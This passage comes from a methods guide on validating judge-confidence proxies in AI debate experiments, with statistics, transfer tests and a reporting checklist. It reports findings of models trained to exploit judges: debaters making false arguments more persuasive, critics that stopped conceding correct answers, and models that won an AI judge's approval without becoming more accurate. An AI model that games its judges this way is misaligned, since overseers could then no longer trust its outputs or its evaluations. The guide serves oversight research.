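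Researchers can avoid calculating *ρ* by bootstrapping whole questions, calculating both AUROCs on each resample and recording the difference. This also accounts for the dependence between judgments that share a question, which McNemar's test in its simple form does not.

### Test the proxy on new domains, judges, debaters and protocols

A proxy may work only under the conditions in which the researchers chose it. To check, they can freeze everything they fitted, including thresholds and conversions to probabilities, and test the proxy on data they did not use for fitting. Changing one condition at a time makes a failure easier to explain.

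| New condition | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| Domain | The proxy relied on a feature of the original questions, such as their mix of easy and hard ones |
| Judges | It relied on how the original judges used the scale or on what they already knew |
| Debaters | The original debaters argued less convincingly when they had to lie, and the new ones don't |
| Protocol | It relied on something the format allowed, such as questioning the debaters |

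If only the proxy's predicted probabilities are wrong, the researchers can recalibrate it with some questions from the new condition. Recalibration won't help if the proxy's AUROC has fallen to chance.

A lower AUROC in the new data may be noise, so the plan should define success and failure. For example, the proxy could pass if its whole 90% range is above 0.60 and fail if the whole range is below 0.60, with any other result treated as inconclusive. If the true AUROC is 0.70 and the accuracy and design effect are the same as before, each new condition needs about 340 judgments for an 80% chance of passing.

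A transfer test by Carro and colleagues shows why this rule is needed. Some judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another subtopic of the same technology. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered the question that had been debated. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over. But the 95% range for the difference ran from 15 points in favour of the new subtopic to 13 points against it. A 13-point loss would erase most of debate's 16-point gain, so it remains unclear whether the benefit carries over.

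Elasky and colleagues are more cautious about their results on programming and logic. Debate helped there only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they call for further validation before assuming the same holds for tasks that are harder to check. A related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommends checking two things before using debate labels on a new kind of task: whether the critic has that advantage, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or simply believes them. Both checks are also useful in a study of proxies. If the judge simply believes the critic, for example, the judge's confidence measures how convincing the critic was.

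### Retest after training the debaters

Training debaters to win a particular judge's approval lets them learn what persuades that judge, which debaters that only follow a prompt have had no chance to do. This can change how well a proxy predicts accuracy. Suppose judges' confidence averages 0.80 when they are right and 0.70 when they are wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each case. Confidence then separates right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. If training makes false arguments more persuasive and average confidence in wrong verdicts rises to 0.78, AUROC falls to 0.54, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

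In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics often conceded early in training that a solution was correct. Late in training they rarely did, even when their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, because the reward favoured attacking. A researcher who had tested only prompted critics might have chosen concession as a sign that a solution was right, and that sign would have almost disappeared during training. When there was no critic, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge was not trained. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players, as their word limits did.

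Agreement among judges can also become a weaker sign that an answer is right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models to win approval from an AI judge, without any debate. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou also had three judges from different model families assess the answers. Before training, all three approved right answers at a rate 31 percentage points higher than wrong ones. After training, the gap was 9 points.

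In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026), the stability of a model's repeated final answers still predicted correctness after reinforcement learning, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. That signal comes from the model's own answers, so researchers have to measure whether a judge's confidence would remain as predictive once the model has learned to persuade that judge.

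They can do so by setting aside questions with known answers that neither the debaters nor the judge see in training, and repeating the test at several stages. Collecting 340 human judgments at each of three stages would cost about $7,100 at the earlier rate of $7 per judgment. The thresholds should stay as they were before training, since a company without an answer key could not adjust them.

### Two recent papers on validating scores

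Weon and Kang show how a score can appear valid because it relies on the same evidence as the label used to check it. One score was meant to detect when only one of two language models refused a request, by comparing the first 50 characters of their responses. It predicted almost perfectly whether refusal keywords appeared in only one of those openings (AUROC 0.985), but it was much worse at predicting whether only one model had refused (AUROC 0.592). When Weon and Kang applied the keyword rule to the rest of each response instead, the AUROC of 0.985 fell to 0.693.

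Debate studies can make the same mistake by checking a judge's confidence against the majority verdict of other judges who read the same debate. A misleading quotation can make one judge confident and also persuade the rest of the panel. Confidence would then predict the majority verdict well but accuracy poorly.

Weon and Kang recommend stating which text the score and the label each use, reporting how well the score predicts both the label and the real target, and releasing the individual outputs. In a random sample of 38 papers on choosing which AI model should handle a request, they found none that released those outputs and only three that checked their label against the real target. They report that 13 of their own 20 test cases ended undecided and that they added five rules after seeing results. They then froze the procedure and ran it once on new data, and the result was again undecided.

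Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider what researchers can check with no correct labels at all. Their case is a Norwegian public agency that wants to compare the safety of several language models. An "auditor" model questions each candidate, and a judge model scores the conversation. They ran three checks on these scores:

- **Response to a known difference.** The scores separated ordinary models from versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00.
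- **Source of the variation.** The candidate model explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did (partial eta squared of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25).
- **Stability.** For ordinary models, a single run differed from the average of ten by about 8.3 points out of 100, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

A debate study could borrow these checks for moral dilemmas. The researchers could weaken one side's arguments to see whether the proxy responds, measure how much of its variation comes from the debates and how much from the judges, and rerun the debates. Gautam and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient. This is especially true for debate, where confidence could pass all three checks and still be highest when a skilled debater has misled everyone. The checks are a useful addition to a test with known answers but can't replace it.

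### Reporting checklist

A report on a label-free proxy should include:

- the dated plan, every later change and the reason for it
- the decision the proxy is meant to inform, the unit of analysis and the primary measure
- the numbers of questions, judges, debates and protocols, and of correct and wrong judgments
- the versions of all models, their prompts and word limits, and any training against a judge
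- what each judge read, and which judges read the same debate
- the main estimate, with a range that allows for shared questions and judges
- the equivalence bounds, and whether the result is useful, too weak or undecided
- every proxy and measure tested, including those that showed nothing
- the exclusions, and the result without them
- results for each new domain, group of judges, set of debaters and protocol
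- the proxy score, verdict and correct answer for every judgment, along with the transcripts
- the uses that the study did not test
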